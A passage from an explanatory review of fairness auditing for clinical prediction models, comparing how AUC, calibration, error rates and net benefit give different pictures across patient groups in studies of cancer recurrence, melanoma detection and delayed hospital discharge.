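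When Khor and colleagues included race in their model, the gap in AUC between groups shrank because the model became worse at ranking risk among Black patients, the group where it had done best. Their AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and no other group's AUC rose. Narrowing the gap this way would not count as an improvement under a minimum standard.

Many of the differences are also uncertain. Only about 60 to 75 patients in each of the two smallest groups had a recurrence within three years. The separate models have a gap of 1.2 points in false negative rates, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 13.1. The interval excludes the estimate because chance and resampling both inflate gaps like this one. The data can't reliably show that separate models have more equal false negative rates than the other models.

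Net benefit gives yet another picture. The figures below are percentages of the highest net benefit possible in each group:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Race included | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Close monitoring for everyone | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Including race helps two groups and harms the other two, so neither model is better for everyone. For Hispanic patients, both models and the two more complicated approaches do worse than monitoring everyone closely. The model without race missed 12% of recurrences in this group. If one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 cases of needless monitoring, these misses outweigh the needless monitoring that the model avoided.

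Khor and colleagues don't discuss this result and give no confidence intervals for net benefit, so the shortfall could be due to chance. But it would matter to a doctor deciding whether to use any of these models for Hispanic patients, and none of the gaps between groups shows it.

They conclude that including race improved fairness on several measures. The strongest evidence is the improved calibration for Black patients. They also stress that race is a social category that stands in for the effects of racism and unequal access to care, and that including it doesn't remove those causes. Researchers have replaced race with other information in some other clinical models without losing accuracy in any group, which would be a better solution where possible.

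### Skin cancer: similar AUCs, different false alarms

Dominique and colleagues tested the winning model from a 2020 competition to recognise melanoma in skin images. On the competition's 10,982 test images, the model's AUC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people. AUC didn't differ significantly between women and men of similar ages. An auditor who checked only AUC would have concluded that the model worked equally well for these groups.

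The researchers then tried the model on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. They used a threshold that caught about 95% of melanomas. The results by age were:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 307 | 296 |
| Melanomas | 32 | 63 |
| AUC | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| True positive rate | 94% | 97% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 76% |

The two age groups have similar AUCs and true positive rates, so an auditor using either metric would see little difference between them. But their false positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. The model would flag three quarters of the older people's harmless moles, perhaps leading to needless biopsies.

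Accurate scores could also produce a gap like that, because melanomas made up 21% of the older people's images and 10% of the younger people's. An auditor has to check calibration to find out whether the scores are wrong.

Dominique and colleagues did this with the method that trains other models to predict where the scores are wrong. They found significant overestimates and underestimates in both datasets. Apart from the score itself, age was the characteristic most strongly associated with the errors. They also separately tested two of the many smaller models that make up the winning model, one that used patients' details and one that didn't. On the competition images, age was a leading factor in overestimates only for the one that didn't. Using age as an input might therefore reduce the problem, though comparing two models isn't enough to establish that.

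The method shows that the errors are related to age, but not how large they are at each age. The researchers also set the tolerance to zero, so with thousands of images, even errors too small to affect a patient's care could be statistically significant. A calibration curve for each age group would show whether the errors matter at the threshold.

The results also don't show that the model is fair across skin tones. The researchers found no significant differences in AUC between people with the two lightest skin types, but the groups were small. Among men, the competition's second-placed model had an AUC of 0.93 for one type and 0.81 for the other, and even that difference wasn't significant. Only 22 of the 603 images came from people with the fourth of the six standard skin types, and none came from people with the two darkest.

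### Delayed discharge: a better model with a wider gap

Older patients often stay in hospital after they have recovered because they have no suitable care to go to. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) built models to predict these delays so that health services could arrange support earlier. They used about nine million admissions of people aged 65 and over in Ontario between 2004 and 2022, of which 8.9% led to a delay.

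The better of their two models had an AUC of 0.82. For three measures, they divided one group's result by another's, so a ratio of 1 meant equality, and they treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. They compared women with men, rural with urban patients, and patients from areas with very unstable housing with all other patients.

The model looked fair when judged by ranking, with AUC ratios close to 1 and ratios for ranking across groups generally above 0.9. But the ratios for expected calibration error often fell outside the acceptable range, especially for sex and housing.

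The original scores were far too high for everyone because the researchers had trained the models on data in which delays were much more common than in reality. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which applies a single logistic formula to all the scores. The average calibration error fell from 0.323 to 0.138, and the AUC didn't change, but the ratios between groups moved further from 1. An auditor's verdict on the correction would therefore have depended on whether they looked at overall calibration or the ratios.

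The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was worse off. Suppose a model overestimates risk by 0.30 in one group and by 0.32 in another, so the ratio of the errors is 1.07. If a correction lowers every score by 0.29, the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.03, and the ratio rises to 3. The scores are now much more accurate for both groups, and the difference between their errors is still 0.02. Ghazalbash and colleagues plotted ratios instead of each group's error, so their results can't show whether this happened in Ontario.

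Different base rates can also push the ratio of calibration errors away from 1. Delays followed 10.3% of women's admissions and 7.6% of men's. If a model overestimated every risk by the same proportion, women's calibration error would be almost 1.4 times men's, outside the acceptable range. The same would be true for patients from areas with unstable housing.

The calibration errors are puzzling because the simpler model's average error after scaling was 0.144, larger than the average risk, even though its intercept of 0.01 and slope of 1.01 were almost ideal. The researchers may have weighted every bin of scores equally, so that a few patients with very high scores counted as much as the many with low ones. A calibration curve for each group would have been easier to interpret than a ratio of these errors.

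Ghazalbash and colleagues then fitted a separate correction for each group to narrow the gaps. Correcting by housing worked best, bringing the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for housing and for rural patients remained between 1.21 and 1.36. Correcting by sex made errors for men and women nearly equal but did less for patients from areas with unstable housing. The AUC ratios stayed between 0.966 and 0.989 throughout, so an auditor who checked only AUC would have seen almost no difference between these versions of the model.

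The researchers also calculated net benefit, but only to compare the models, not the groups. At a 20% threshold, the better model had a net benefit of 0.020 per patient and the simpler one 0.013. Calculating it for women, rural patients and people in unstable housing would help show whether the remaining calibration errors lead to worse decisions about their care.
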